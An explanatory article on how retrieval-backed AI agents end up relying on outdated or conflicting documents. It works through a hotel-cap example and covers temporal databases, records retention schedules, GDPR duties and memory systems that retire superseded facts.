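# Keeping an AI agent's knowledge consistent when its source documents age and conflict

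## How documents go out of date and how agents come to rely on them

A retrieval-backed agent is an AI system that searches a store of documents and uses the passages it finds to answer a question or take an action. Companies and public bodies build these agents on their policies, manuals, contracts and internal notes. When an employee asks about the hotel allowance, for example, the agent finds the travel policy and replies. It might also use that policy to approve or reject an expense claim on its own. The agent's language model learned nothing about the company's travel rules in training, so the answer or decision depends almost entirely on the passages the search returns.

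The passages in an agent's store go out of date, and some conflict with one another. An agent that keeps notes on its own work may also go on using conclusions it drew from documents the company has since replaced. Keeping the agent's knowledge consistent means getting it to follow current rules when its store also holds outdated ones.

A stale document was correct when its author wrote it but no longer applies, such as a memo that predates a reversal of established knowledge. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 such reversals from dated official sources in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but guidelines later dropped or narrowed that advice. American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades under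 a doctrine that the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

An organisation's documents usually come to contradict each other because different people revise them in different years, and a change to one policy can leave a related one untouched. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) used software to look for contradictions in a university's staff regulations and in 27 volumes of the US Department of Defense's rules on civilian personnel. They counted only contradictions that several models flagged and a person confirmed against the originals, and found three at the university and two at the department. The true number may be higher, and the count doesn't show how common contradictions are in other organisations.

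Outdated documents can affect live systems. In March 2026 Amazon, answering press reports about outages on its shopping site, wrote that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company blamed the breadth of the outage on its own systems, which let one user error spread too far, and denied that AI was the cause. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document for the review meeting had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. It is unclear how much AI tools contributed to the other outages.

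### How a passage reaches the model

OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's hosted document search, gives typical settings for preparing files for search. By default, the software cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring chunks share 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the edge of one chunk normally appears whole in another. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The chunks and vectors go into the index, which the agent searches, while the original files stay in the archive.

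When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector q, and the software compares q with the vector c of each chunk. The usual measure of embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing, though they share no keywords, and 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake. The search returns the best-matching chunks, up to ten unless the developer asks for more, each with its score and file name. The software then gives these chunks and the question to the language model, which writes the answer.

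None of these steps tests whether a passage still holds. The formula has two inputs, the question and the chunk, and no term for time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a company changing a period in a policy from 30 days to 60. A question about that period is almost equally similar to both versions.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that comparing new text with old text for similarity, as the new text enters the index, does not reliably catch a change. If one note places a service on port 8000 and a later one places it on port 8080, only a number differs. That is a smaller edit than an ordinary rephrasing, so a contradiction can be closer to the original than a harmless restatement is. On 98 labelled pairs, the average similarity to the original was 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for duplicates. The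 sample is small (22 contradictions, 32 duplicates) and the gap slight. The overlap between the two groups matters more, because a rule that labelled similar pairs as duplicates was right at most two times in three, wherever Yadav set the threshold.

Splitting a file into chunks makes the problem worse because a chunk can lose the context needed to interpret it. Sami and colleagues give the example of the clause "The supervisor shall approve all requests", which on its own might concern leave, overtime or purchasing. Similarly, a policy's effective date may appear only on its first page, so a chunk from page nine would not include it.

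Developers can partly compensate by adding attributes to files. OpenAI's store accepts up to 16 per file, such as a region or a date, and a search can skip files whose attributes do not match. But the attributes are optional, somebody has to fill them in, and an issue date does not show when a rule lapsed. Text from a deleted file may still appear in search results for a short while.

That leaves the model to notice the conflict, and it at least has the retrieved chunks side by side. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConflictRAG* that ordinary retrieval systems are built on the assumption that those chunks agree. In their example, a question about vitamin D retrieves a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800, and a conventional system passes both to the model without flagging either.

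### A hotel cap that changes

Suppose a company has four documents about its travel rules. Policy A, from January 2024, caps hotels at €150 a night. Policy B, issued on 10 February 2026 and in force from 1 March, sets a cap of €180 and doesn't mention Policy A. A separate notice, still in force, sets the cap in Switzerland at €220. An FAQ page from 2025 gives the €150 figure, but nobody adds the page to the index until April 2026.

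On 5 February, five days before Policy B, the company's agent checked two bookings outside Switzerland against Policy A. Both were for €170 a night, booking 58 for 20 February and booking 71 for 12 March. The agent stored the conclusion that both break the cap, which was correct given what the company had published by then. After Policy B, the conclusion is correct only for booking 58, because €170 is within the cap that applies on 12 March.

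### Five situations that look alike

In April, a search for the hotel cap can return €150, €180, €220 and €150 again. The search software treats these as four similar chunks, but the right way to handle them depends on why the numbers differ.

Policies A and B differ because B superseded A. Supersession is the replacement of a document or fact by a later one that governs the same matter. The agent should apply Policy B to nights from 1 March onwards and Policy A to earlier ones. A human reader infers this from the dates and the shared subject, although nothing in Policy B's wording indicates that it replaces Policy A.

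Now suppose that the finance department and the travel office had each issued a cap, €160 and €180, both in force from 1 March. Neither is out of date, so comparing dates cannot resolve the conflict, and someone with authority over both offices has to decide. Sami and colleagues define two clauses as contradictory when some situation falls within the scope of both and no single course of action satisfies both. A clear example is a pair of clauses that give final approval of the same request to different officials. Under this definition, the two caps do not conflict for a traveller, who can obey both by spending €140, but they do for whoever has to rule on a €170 claim, which one cap excludes and the other permits.

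The Swiss notice covers one country and Policy B covers the rest, so €220 and €180 can both be right at once. Similarly, Sami and colleagues compare a leave policy for faculty with a stricter one for temporary staff, which never apply to the same employee. Software that treats any new number as an update will wrongly overwrite one amount with the other.

Documents can also disagree because their writers do. Two articles on whether unlimited holiday is good for employees may reach opposite conclusions even if neither is old or mistaken. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) class this as a separate type of conflict, in which a good answer reports both positions. Company document stores contain many such disagreements, including in supplier reviews and reports on failed projects, and removing one side as obsolete would discard evidence.

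The remaining disagreement is between a retrieved passage and what the model learned in training, and either can be out of date. A model trained before 2024 may have learned the old American doctrine on federal agencies and then retrieve a passage containing the new one, while a newer model may have learned the new doctrine and then retrieve an old memo. Ahmed and colleagues use the term stale-document poisoning for cases where a model answers correctly unaided but wrongly when given an outdated document. They found such cases in all four fields they studied, using genuine recommendations rather than forged ones. The problem doesn't arise with a company's private hotel cap, because the model learned nothing about it in training, but it can arise with drug doses, tax rates and software commands. Researchers use the term knowledge conflict both for disagreement between a passage and the model's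 training and for disagreement among retrieved passages.

### Valid time and recorded time

Database researchers settled on a vocabulary for changing facts in the 1990s. Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues (1998), in *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts*, define the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality that the database models. Recorded time, which they call transaction time, begins when the system stores the fact and lasts for as long as the system keeps it as current. People usually supply valid times, which may lie in the future. The system stamps recorded times itself. They cannot run into the future, and nobody can change past ones. A table with both is bitemporal. If the company indexes each policy on the day it issues it, the hotel example looks like this:

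| Item | Valid time | Recorded from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, €150 | January 2024 to 28 February 2026 | January 2024 |
| Policy B, €180 | from 1 March 2026 | 10 February 2026 |
| FAQ, €150 | ends with Policy A, 28 February 2026 | April 2026 |
| "Booking 58 breaks the cap" | night of 20 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| "Booking 71 breaks the cap" | none, given Policy B | 5 February 2026 |

Between 10 February and the end of the month, the index holds Policy B but Policy A still applies. An agent that always prefers the newest document will wrongly approve €170 for the night of 20 February, and will make the same error in June if asked to audit the February bookings. Booking 58 resembles an example in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025). In a negligence trial, the standard may be the medical knowledge available when the doctor acted, so a system that draws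 only on the newest sources judges the doctor by knowledge that was not available at the time.

The FAQ causes the opposite problem, because it is the most recently recorded item in the store but has the oldest figure. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) gave a memory system the old values for 130 software changes, then all the new ones. The system retired a value whenever a different one arrived for the same item, and it answered 98.5% of questions about the current value correctly. When Yadav repeated the old statements word for word, accuracy fell to 10.8%. Yadav designed the test to provoke this failure, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in practice. The argument behind the test is more general. Rereading an old €150 rule and actually returning to that rule both leave the sequence €150, €180, €150 in the store, but the current value is €180 in the first case and €150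 in the second, so order of arrival isn't enough to determine which is correct.

### Conclusions that outlive their sources

Agents also rely on documents indirectly, through memory. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) overview *Agent memory* lists common forms, including the saved conversation, summaries that replace older parts of it, files of notes that the agent writes for itself, and facts that it extracts and stores separately. Memory saves the agent from working everything out again, but it can preserve a mistaken conclusion after the agent can no longer see the material behind it. A note that the agent only inferred can end up with the same authority as an approved rule.

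Correcting a source does not change the derived conclusions an agent has stored, which are the verdicts, summaries and recommendations it inferred from its sources. *PLACEMEM* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the corrected one. The system replaces the outdated sentence but keeps the summaries and other items it built from that sentence.

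In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much outdated conclusions mislead an agent after the facts behind them are corrected. In each of 50 runs, they gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts about invented entities, six of them false, and let it save yes-or-no conclusions to its memory before they corrected the false facts. On 462 later questions, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory beside the corrected fact, and 99.6% of the time when the researchers removed the conclusion. The set-up is artificial, with tidy logical rules and nonsense names, but it isolates the effect of the old conclusion, which sometimes misled the assistant even though the corrected fact was available.

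Deleting everything that depended on the old fact would go too far, because in the same experiments only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong after the correction. The agent's conclusions about bookings 58 and 71 both rest on Policy A, but Policy B undermines only the one about booking 71. The agent should withdraw that conclusion, meaning that it stops treating it as established without yet asserting the opposite. A new check against €180 then clears the booking. Keeping both conclusions would lead the agent to refuse a claim that the company's rules allow, while discarding both would lose a correct finding about booking 58.

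*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios, tests whether models notice when later information implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. Models that could recognise an outdated memory did not always use the updated one, and they had especially great difficulty when a change to one memory affected others.

### Three tasks and five views

An organisation that runs such an agent has to detect passages that no longer hold or that conflict with each other. It has to retire the outdated passages, so that the agent stops using them even if the archive keeps them. It also has to reconcile the rest, by choosing between current documents that conflict and by repairing conclusions like the one about booking 71. People who work on these tasks disagree about where the effort should go.

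Records managers would give every source document an owner and a place on a retention schedule, the official list of how long to keep each kind of record. Builders of temporal memory would have the store retire an old fact as soon as a new one arrives, but keep its dates for questions about the past. Others would leave the store as it is and let the model judge, when it answers, which of the retrieved passages to follow. Truth maintenance, an older line of AI research, stores each conclusion with its justification, so that the conclusion is dropped when that support fails. Belief revision theory, from philosophy and logic, offers general rules for changing a body of beliefs when new information contradicts it, including giving up no more than the new information requires.

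## Managing the sources through ownership and retention schedules

An agent's answers depend on the passages its search returns, so records managers start with the documents. An ordinary search and model will usually give the right answer about travel policy if the store holds only the current version. If the store instead has four documents with three different figures, every later safeguard has to identify the correct figure, even though the finance department already knows it.

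The best argument for this view is that whoever issued Policy B could have recorded in a few seconds that it replaces Policy A, whereas a model in April has to infer this from dates and subject matter. Fixing the source also has a wider effect. Once someone takes down the old FAQ page, every agent, search tool and employee stops finding it, while a better prompt improves only the agent that uses it.

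### What Microsoft's agent found

Microsoft described such a repair in April 2026. The company was preparing its internal documents for the Employee Self-Service Agent, a chat assistant that answers staff questions about IT support and human resources. It had decommissioned some old sites on SharePoint, its software for internal websites and shared files, without deleting them. The system automatically redirected employees away from the old pages, but the agent could still reach them. According to Kevin Verdeck, a senior IT service operations engineer, it "surfaced ancient information that we didn't even know was still out there".

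The agent also read long support articles with errors buried in them, and regional rules that didn't name their region. The same omission would cause trouble in the hotel example, because a Swiss cap of €220 that doesn't mention Switzerland looks like a company-wide cap.

Microsoft began with a large clean-up, removing decommissioned sites and deleting references to retired programmes and policies. It then made sure all content had an owner to maintain it and set schedules for regular updates. Olivier Cherel, a senior business process manager, said the IT department's sites had previously had no governance at all. Human resources had documents spread over several sites, some without a clear owner, and aimed for a single source on each matter. Staff also improved the tags that show which region or device a document covers. Cherel said teams found they needed a new content management function.

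Microsoft's account is good evidence that forgotten documents reach agents, since its own staff saw it happen, but weaker evidence of how much the clean-up helped. Microsoft expects agents to be much more accurate with well-structured, tagged documents, but it published no before-and-after figures, and it sells both the agent and SharePoint.

Upkeep takes labour, and people tend to skip it. In an earlier article on preparing content for Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft reported that employees often leave tags blank even when a document library has fields for them. Some of its business groups had entered contract and invoice details by hand, but this was slow and expensive, and nobody did it for most documents. Microsoft now uses software, including language models, to fill in many of the fields, and the team behind the employee agent is considering another agent to look for outdated references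 and old processes. Managing the sources at this scale therefore also relies on a model's judgement, but an owner can check a tag before anyone relies on it, which is an advantage over having a model judge the sources at answer time.

Review cycles limit how long an error lasts, but they don't prevent it. If an owner checks a page once a year and the underlying rule changes at a random point between checks, the page will be wrong for six months on average, unless whoever changed the rule also updates the page.

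### How a retention schedule works

A retention schedule governs how long an organisation keeps a document, while ownership and review concern its contents. US federal agencies have a particularly well-documented system, in which the National Archives and Records Administration must approve every schedule.

Under the National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025), a schedule applies to record series, which are groups of records that concern one subject or come from one activity. All of an agency's expense claims might form a series. Staff therefore don't have to decide document by document. The schedule classifies the records in each series as temporary, which means the agency will eventually destroy them, or permanent, which means they go to the National Archives.

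A retention period starts at the cutoff, the point when the records leave active use. The cutoff may depend on a record's age or on an event, such as the closing of a case. For instance, agencies destroy certain mandatory reports six years after submitting them.

The schedule also gives an agency the authority to destroy records. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about the General Records Schedules* explains that each entry in the general schedules, which cover records common to many agencies, has a code identifying the legal authority to destroy or transfer the records. An agency must treat records without an approved schedule as permanent. Approval can take up to six months for a simple schedule and a year or more for a complex one, partly because the public has 45 days to comment on proposals to destroy unscheduled records. Once approved, the retention period is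 both a minimum and a maximum. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, an agency must dispose of temporary records when the period ends, apart from listed exceptions.

The most important exception is a legal hold, in which an agency suspends the destruction of records needed for a lawsuit, audit or investigation, even if their retention period has run out. An agency acting on a court order does not need the National Archives' approval but must notify it within 30 days. Under another rule in the eCFR, the National Archives can also withdraw all agencies' authority to destroy a type of record.

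### The hotel cap under a real entry

If the company in the hotel example were a federal agency, its travel policies would probably fall under item 030 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.7* (2022), which covers policy documents on administrative functions. Its examples include payroll, procurement and human capital, but not travel. The instruction is "Destroy when superseded, obsolete, or no longer needed for business, whichever is later."

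The publication of Policy B on 10 February 2026 doesn't start the retention countdown for Policy A, which still governs every night until the end of the month. Policy B supersedes it on 1 March, but the agency still needs the old cap because travellers are filing claims for February. If the last of these claims arrives by 30 April and the auditors finish with them on 30 June, the latest of the three conditions is met that day and the agency may then destroy Policy A.

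Suppose that on 15 June the traveller with booking 58 contests the refusal of the €170 claim. The old cap is evidence in that dispute, so the agency's lawyers place a hold on Policy A. If the dispute ends on 20 November, the agency can destroy Policy A then, almost nine months after it stopped applying to new bookings.

Somebody has to record these dates, because software can act on an event only if the document's metadata includes it. The date a document was superseded is easy to store, but "no longer needed for business" is a judgement. The National Archives advises agencies to use such wording sparingly in their own schedules, because it leaves the decision to individual users and often leads them to keep records too long or destroy them too early. Item 030, the general entry for administrative policies, nevertheless uses it.

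For an agent, the useful result of this work is one line of metadata, such as "superseded by Policy B from 1 March 2026". A records manager needs this information to start the retention period, and the index in the hotel example lacked it.

Under the National Archives' guide, a copy posted on an internal website is a separate record because it serves a different purpose from the original, and it needs its own disposal authority. Destroying the master copy of Policy A would therefore leave the intranet copy in place, where an agent could still index it.

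### When an agent's output becomes a record

Agents also produce documents, and on 21 August 2026 the National Archives sent federal agencies guidance on how the Federal Records Act applies to them. According to its covering note, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers only that act, not privacy, security or the disclosure of evidence in lawsuits.

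Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. The output is more likely to be a record if staff used it in official business, relied on it for a decision, passed it to others or built it into an agency system. An employee who asks an AI system some exploratory questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, has probably created no records. An AI-generated meeting summary that one person keeps as a reminder is probably not a record unless that person circulates it. Once an output is a record, the agency applies the schedule for that type of document, so an email drafted with AI follows the schedule for emails.

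The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lets agencies destroy many records quickly. Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs for only a short time, generally less than 180 days. The agency can destroy them when it no longer needs them. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which exist only to create a later record. The agency can destroy these once it has created or updated the final record, or when it no longer needs them for business, whichever is later.

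Neither item covers a record that an agency needs for its legal or financial duties, or one that helps it make, review or prove a decision. The August guidance's summary of the two items omits the clause about decisions, so an agency that read only the summary could wrongly conclude that an agent's verdicts are disposable.

The guidance lists five common uses of AI, and in each a person prompts the system. None involves an agent that stores conclusions of its own accord, so applying the rules to an agent's memory takes some inference. For the hotel example, again treating the company as an agency, the results would probably be these:

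| What the system has stored | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and vectors made from Policy A | Intermediary | They resemble files made as input for another system |
| A one-off answer about the current cap | Transitory | It resembles a query for one-time reference |
| A summary of the travel rules that nobody has used | Not a record, or transitory | The agency has not acted on it |
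| The verdict on booking 58, after the agency refuses the claim | Record, kept with the claim | It is evidence of a decision |
| The verdict on booking 71, if the agency refuses the claim and later pays it | Record, kept with the claim | It is evidence of a decision, although the verdict was wrong for that night |

The comparisons in the first two rows come from examples in the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023). The third row is uncertain because the August guidance treats unused AI answers as probably not records, while the 2025 guide classes the outputs of information systems, including query results, as records that need a schedule unless they are transitory. A cautious agency would treat unused summaries as transitory and set a date for deleting them.

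A summary may start out disposable and become a record when an official relies on it, so an agency can't set one retention period for everything in an agent's memory. The agency has to log which stored items someone used, and for what. Item 010 also excludes output files that summarise unscheduled electronic records, so the agency may need its own schedule for those summaries.

These rules bind only federal agencies, and each agency decides which of its AI materials are records. A private company can still use the central test of whether anyone relied on the output.

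### Personal data

When documents or stored conclusions concern identifiable people, European companies have separate duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its accuracy principle requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

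The hotel cap isn't personal data, but the note "this traveller's booking 71 breaks the cap" is. After Policy B, that note is inaccurate for deciding the traveller's claim, so the company has to correct or erase it. For an auditor who asks what the agent concluded on 5 February, the same note is an accurate record. The reference to purposes arguably allows the company to keep the note in an audit file while requiring its removal from the memory the agent uses to decide claims.

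Under the storage limitation principle, organisations may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose of processing it requires. The principle has an exception, subject to safeguards, for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest. A national archive can use that exception, but a company's files of old expense claims would not normally qualify, so the company needs a reason and an end date for keeping them. An agent's notes about named employees or customers need a reason and an end date too. An agent memory with no expiry rule is hard to reconcile with this principle, even if its contents are accurate.

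In October 2025, Germany's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the DSK, issued legal and technical guidance for companies and public bodies that use or plan to use retrieval-augmented generation (*Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, 2025). DSK (2025) found that retrieval can make a system's output more accurate and easier to trace, for example by tying it to content that people can check. But the gain in accuracy depends on the documents, and an answer that cites the 2025 FAQ page is easy to trace but still gives the wrong cap.

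### Keeping a record without using it

The main objection to relying on retention schedules is that they set how long to keep a document, regardless of whether it is still true. They often require an organisation to keep documents its agent should no longer use. Under the National Archives' *A Disposition Guide for Common Program- and Mission-Related Records* (2025), directives, procedures and operating manuals about an agency's main work are typically permanent records. Another federal entry, approved in the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2015), forbids destruction until at least six years after the project or transaction is complete or superseded. The University of Idaho lists procedure and desk manuals as "US +3, then destroy", which appears to mean three years after a newer version supersedes them. If an agency followed its schedules perfectly and connected an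 AI agent to everything it kept, the agent would search decades of superseded manuals alongside the current ones.

A document can also become wrong without any event that would change its status under a retention schedule. When medical guidelines dropped routine beta-blockers for some heart patients, a hospital memo recommending them would still have counted as in active use if nobody had replaced it. Catching the error would take a review or an owner who follows the field.

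A records manager would separate the archive from the index and give each its own rules. The archive keeps originals for as long as the schedule and any legal holds require. The index holds only what the agent needs to answer current questions. Removing a document from the index then doesn't destroy the record, so its owner can remove it as soon as it stops being useful, without waiting for the retention period to end or for a lawyer's approval.

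A company could also refuse to index any document without a named owner, a stated scope and a date from which it applies. It would then have rejected the 2025 FAQ page in April 2026, or the page's owner would have noticed the old figure while filling in these details. The Swiss notice would have entered the index with "Switzerland" as its scope.

The day a document is superseded is usually the wrong day to retire it. If the company removes Policy A from the index on 1 March, its agent will find only the €180 cap when it handles a February claim, and will wrongly approve €170 for the night of 20 February. Policy A has to stay until the last February claim is in, which was 30 April in the example. For those two months the index contains both caps, and the agent needs their dates to choose between them. Separation therefore leaves far fewer outdated passages for the agent to find, but the agent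 still has to handle dates.

After 30 April, the everyday agent should refuse questions about February or pass them on, because its index no longer contains the rule that applied then. An auditor could instead use a separate archive search that requires a date with each query.

### Taking stale content away from Copilot

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can carry out part of this separation with existing settings. Copilot answers from the files and sites a user has access to, so an old site remains a possible source until someone restricts it. Two Microsoft employees, Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, presented the main controls at a conference in April 2026:

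| Control | What it does | Effect on what Copilot can retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Content Discovery | Excludes a chosen SharePoint site from Copilot and agents | Removes the site as a source |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to one group of users | Removes it for everyone outside the group, but not for members |
| Site lifecycle policies | Find stale or ownerless sites and contact the owners; if nobody replies, the site can become read-only or go to an archive | Depends on the outcome, since Copilot only needs to read a site |
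| Data Lifecycle Management | Keeps or deletes users' exchanges with Copilot | Does not affect the source documents |

Restricted Content Discovery comes closest to separating archive from index, because the site stays where it is and is hidden only from Copilot and the agents. Administrators set it, and Microsoft was testing a version that lets them delegate this to the people who run each site. Making a site read-only stops people from changing it, which could preserve an error. Archiving looks more promising. Ke and Minasyan present it as a way to improve Copilot's answers, but they don't state whether Copilot can still draw on an archived site, so a company should test that before relying on archiving.

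The controls for stale content work on whole sites. They suit the decommissioned sites that Microsoft found, but would miss the hotel FAQ, a single outdated page on a travel site that employees visit every day. An inactive site can also be correct, for example if it holds a parental leave rule that few people look up. Activity therefore helps to decide roughly which owners to contact, but it is a poor test of whether a document still applies. The owner of an outdated page on a busy site has to delete the page or move it to a site that Copilot can't search.

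### What has to follow a deletion

Removing the original file leaves behind the chunks and vectors made from it in the index, along with any summaries, notes or saved answers that the agent has based on it. When the company removes Policy A from the index at the end of April, it has to trace all of these.

Chunks and their vectors are the easiest to delete if the software stored the file's identifier with each chunk when it built the index, because it can then delete every entry with that identifier. But a copy of Policy A on another site has a different identifier, so someone has to look for duplicates first. Deleted entries may also still appear in search results for a while, as OpenAI warns about its own document store.

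Caches are easy to forget. Some systems save time and money by reusing stored answers to common questions. An employee who asks in May about the hotel cap could then get February's answer of €150 without the agent searching. The company can attach source identifiers to cached answers and clear them along with the source file, or have every cached answer expire within a day or so.

Summaries are harder because one summary often draws on several documents. A "guide to our travel rules" that the agent wrote in January may combine Policy A with the Swiss notice and the rules on rail travel. Deleting it without replacing it loses material that is still correct, and editing out one figure may leave other sentences that depended on it. It is safer to have the agent replace the summary with a new one written from the documents still in the index. Otherwise the company ends up with a corrected policy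 and outdated summaries of it, as in *PLACEMEM*'s refund example.

A legal hold complicates the clean-up. If the traveller with booking 58 contests the refusal, the company may have to show which passages the agent retrieved when it made its decision. Clearing the index and the agent's memory without keeping a log would destroy that evidence. Under the National Archives' guidance, an audit trail of AI use becomes a federal record when an agency captures it for an investigation, and a private company in a dispute would want the same material. The company should copy the relevant log entries into the case file before it deletes anything, and keep that file inaccessible to the agent.

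Afterwards the company can test the agent by asking it the questions that Policy A used to answer. If it still answers €150, the figure is probably in a note or saved conversation, in the agent's own words and with no identifier to search for. Without a record of which sources each note relies on, the company can either leave the notes alone and risk more errors, or delete everything the agent stored before 1 March, including its correct finding on booking 58.

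## Retiring an old fact when a new one is recorded

Even after a careful clean-up, the company's index has to hold both hotel caps until employees have submitted the last February claim. Developers of temporal memory want the software to determine which cap is current when it stores them. A rule marks the old fact as ended when the software stores its replacement, so a search for the current cap returns only one figure.

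### Why settle it at storage time

When Policy B enters the store, it clearly came after Policy A. But when an employee asks a question, the search sorts passages by similarity, so the model has to work out the order again each time. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tested this in a simulated household, where an agent had to report an object's current location after one or more moves. An agent that searched the reports and worked out the latest one itself was always right after one move, but only 43% of the time after four moves and 25% after eight. The reports it needed were nearly always among the ten it retrieved, and it scored at least 94% when the researchers put them in order. A store that updated each location as the reports came in was right every time. The agent ran on a small model, and a stronger one might sort the reports better.

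Old values can mislead a model even when the search ranks the current one first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. It compared two stores that returned the same top result for each question, but only one filled the places below it with outdated statements about the same fact. One model answered 33% of questions correctly with the outdated statements present and 98% without them. Another model scored 68% and 98%. The gap almost vanished when Murshed printed the year beside each statement, so the case for hiding old values is strongest where the store has no reliable dates to show.

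### Rows with two kinds of time

The design comes from databases. Yadav traces it to a 1985 taxonomy by Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn, and the 2011 SQL standard supports tables that track both valid time and recorded time. These bitemporal tables store each version of a fact in its own row, and memory systems often add a column that links an old row to the one that replaced it.

Suppose the company issued and indexed the Swiss notice in June 2025, with effect from 1 July. A person who had read all four documents would fill in the table like this:

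| Row | Fact | Value | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded at | Superseded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel cap, general | €150 | January 2024 | 28 February 2026 | January 2024 | Row 3 |
| 2 | Hotel cap, Switzerland | €220 | 1 July 2025 | open | June 2025 | none |
| 3 | Hotel cap, general | €180 | 1 March 2026 | open | 10 February 2026 | none |

The FAQ gets no row, because it only repeats the value in row 1.

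To check a claim, the software picks the row whose valid time includes the night in question, which gives €150 for 20 February and €180 for 12 March. An auditor may instead want to know whether the agent's verdict on booking 71 was reasonable on 5 February. The software then ignores row 3, which it recorded five days later, and the end date in row 1, which came from row 3. This leaves €150 as the cap for 12 March, so the verdict was correct given what the company had published. The software needs the link in the last column to identify which end dates to ignore.

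The link also makes mistakes reversible. If the finance department withdrew Policy B as an error, the software could follow the link back to row 1 and reopen it. Keeping closed rows takes more storage. In Murshed's test, the store held 995 statements instead of 467, but accuracy did not fall as long as the software matched statements to facts correctly.

### MemStrata's replacement rule

To fill in such a table automatically, the software needs a test for when one statement replaces another. Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, splits each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, so "The hotel cap is €150" becomes "hotel cap", "is" and "€150". It then looks for an open row with the same key, meaning the same subject and relation. If that row has a different object, the software closes it, links it to the new statement and opens a row for the new value. If the object is the same, it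 treats the statement as a repeat. If there is no such row, it treats the fact as new.

The rule does not use embedding similarity, because similarity is a poor guide to contradictions. Yadav reports an AUROC of 0.59 on the 98 pairs described earlier, which means that a randomly chosen restatement had a 59% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind, where 50% is chance level. The other pairs included added details and unrelated facts as well as contradictions, so the figure does not show how well similarity separates restatements from contradictions alone.

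The rule's comparison step needs no language model, as Yadav stresses. But a model first extracts the triple from each statement, and the rule can only match keys that the model has worded consistently.

Yadav tested MemStrata on renamed functions, changed settings, software upgrades and altered web addresses, with 20 to 30 cases of each. The old and new sentences were identical except for the value, so only the order of arrival showed which was current. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. When Yadav switched off only the replacement rule, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%. MemStrata took about two seconds to retrieve the context for an answer, while systems that used a model to check or reorder the passages took 16 to 18 seconds.

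Part of the accuracy gap exists because the model, with ordinary retrieval, often declined to choose between two values. In the test of changed settings, it attempted only 6 of 20 questions. When Yadav made it answer, it was right 63% to 85% of the time and gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. MemStrata gave the outdated value at most 3% of the time, which is still a large improvement for an agent that has to approve or refuse claims.

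These results come from short, templated sentences and a single answering model with seven billion parameters, and Yadav works for the business behind MemStrata. In a separate test with the changes embedded in ordinary prose, the extractor produced usable keys in about 44% of cases. MemStrata then scored 62%, below the 74% for retrieval with a model reordering the passages. Yadav left this test out of the main results, considering it a flawed measure of the rule because it mostly measures extraction. But a company using the system would depend on extraction too, and most policies read more like prose than like configuration files.

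### Recognising the same fact

A travel policy may say "hotel cap", a later one "nightly accommodation limit" and the FAQ "lodging allowance". If the software gives each phrase its own key, all three rows stay marked as current.

Murshed found that a store that matched names exactly put the current statement first for 97% of questions when every statement gave its subject's full name, but for 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. With matching by embedding similarity, the figure fell from 86% to 51%. Software with a complete list of alternative names reached 78% with the short forms, and 91% when it also used the list to interpret the question.

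A language model asked to judge whether two statements concerned the same fact could not replace the list of names. With short forms it reached 46%, mainly because it failed to join statements about the same fact. Murshed didn't give the model the list, and it might have done better with it.

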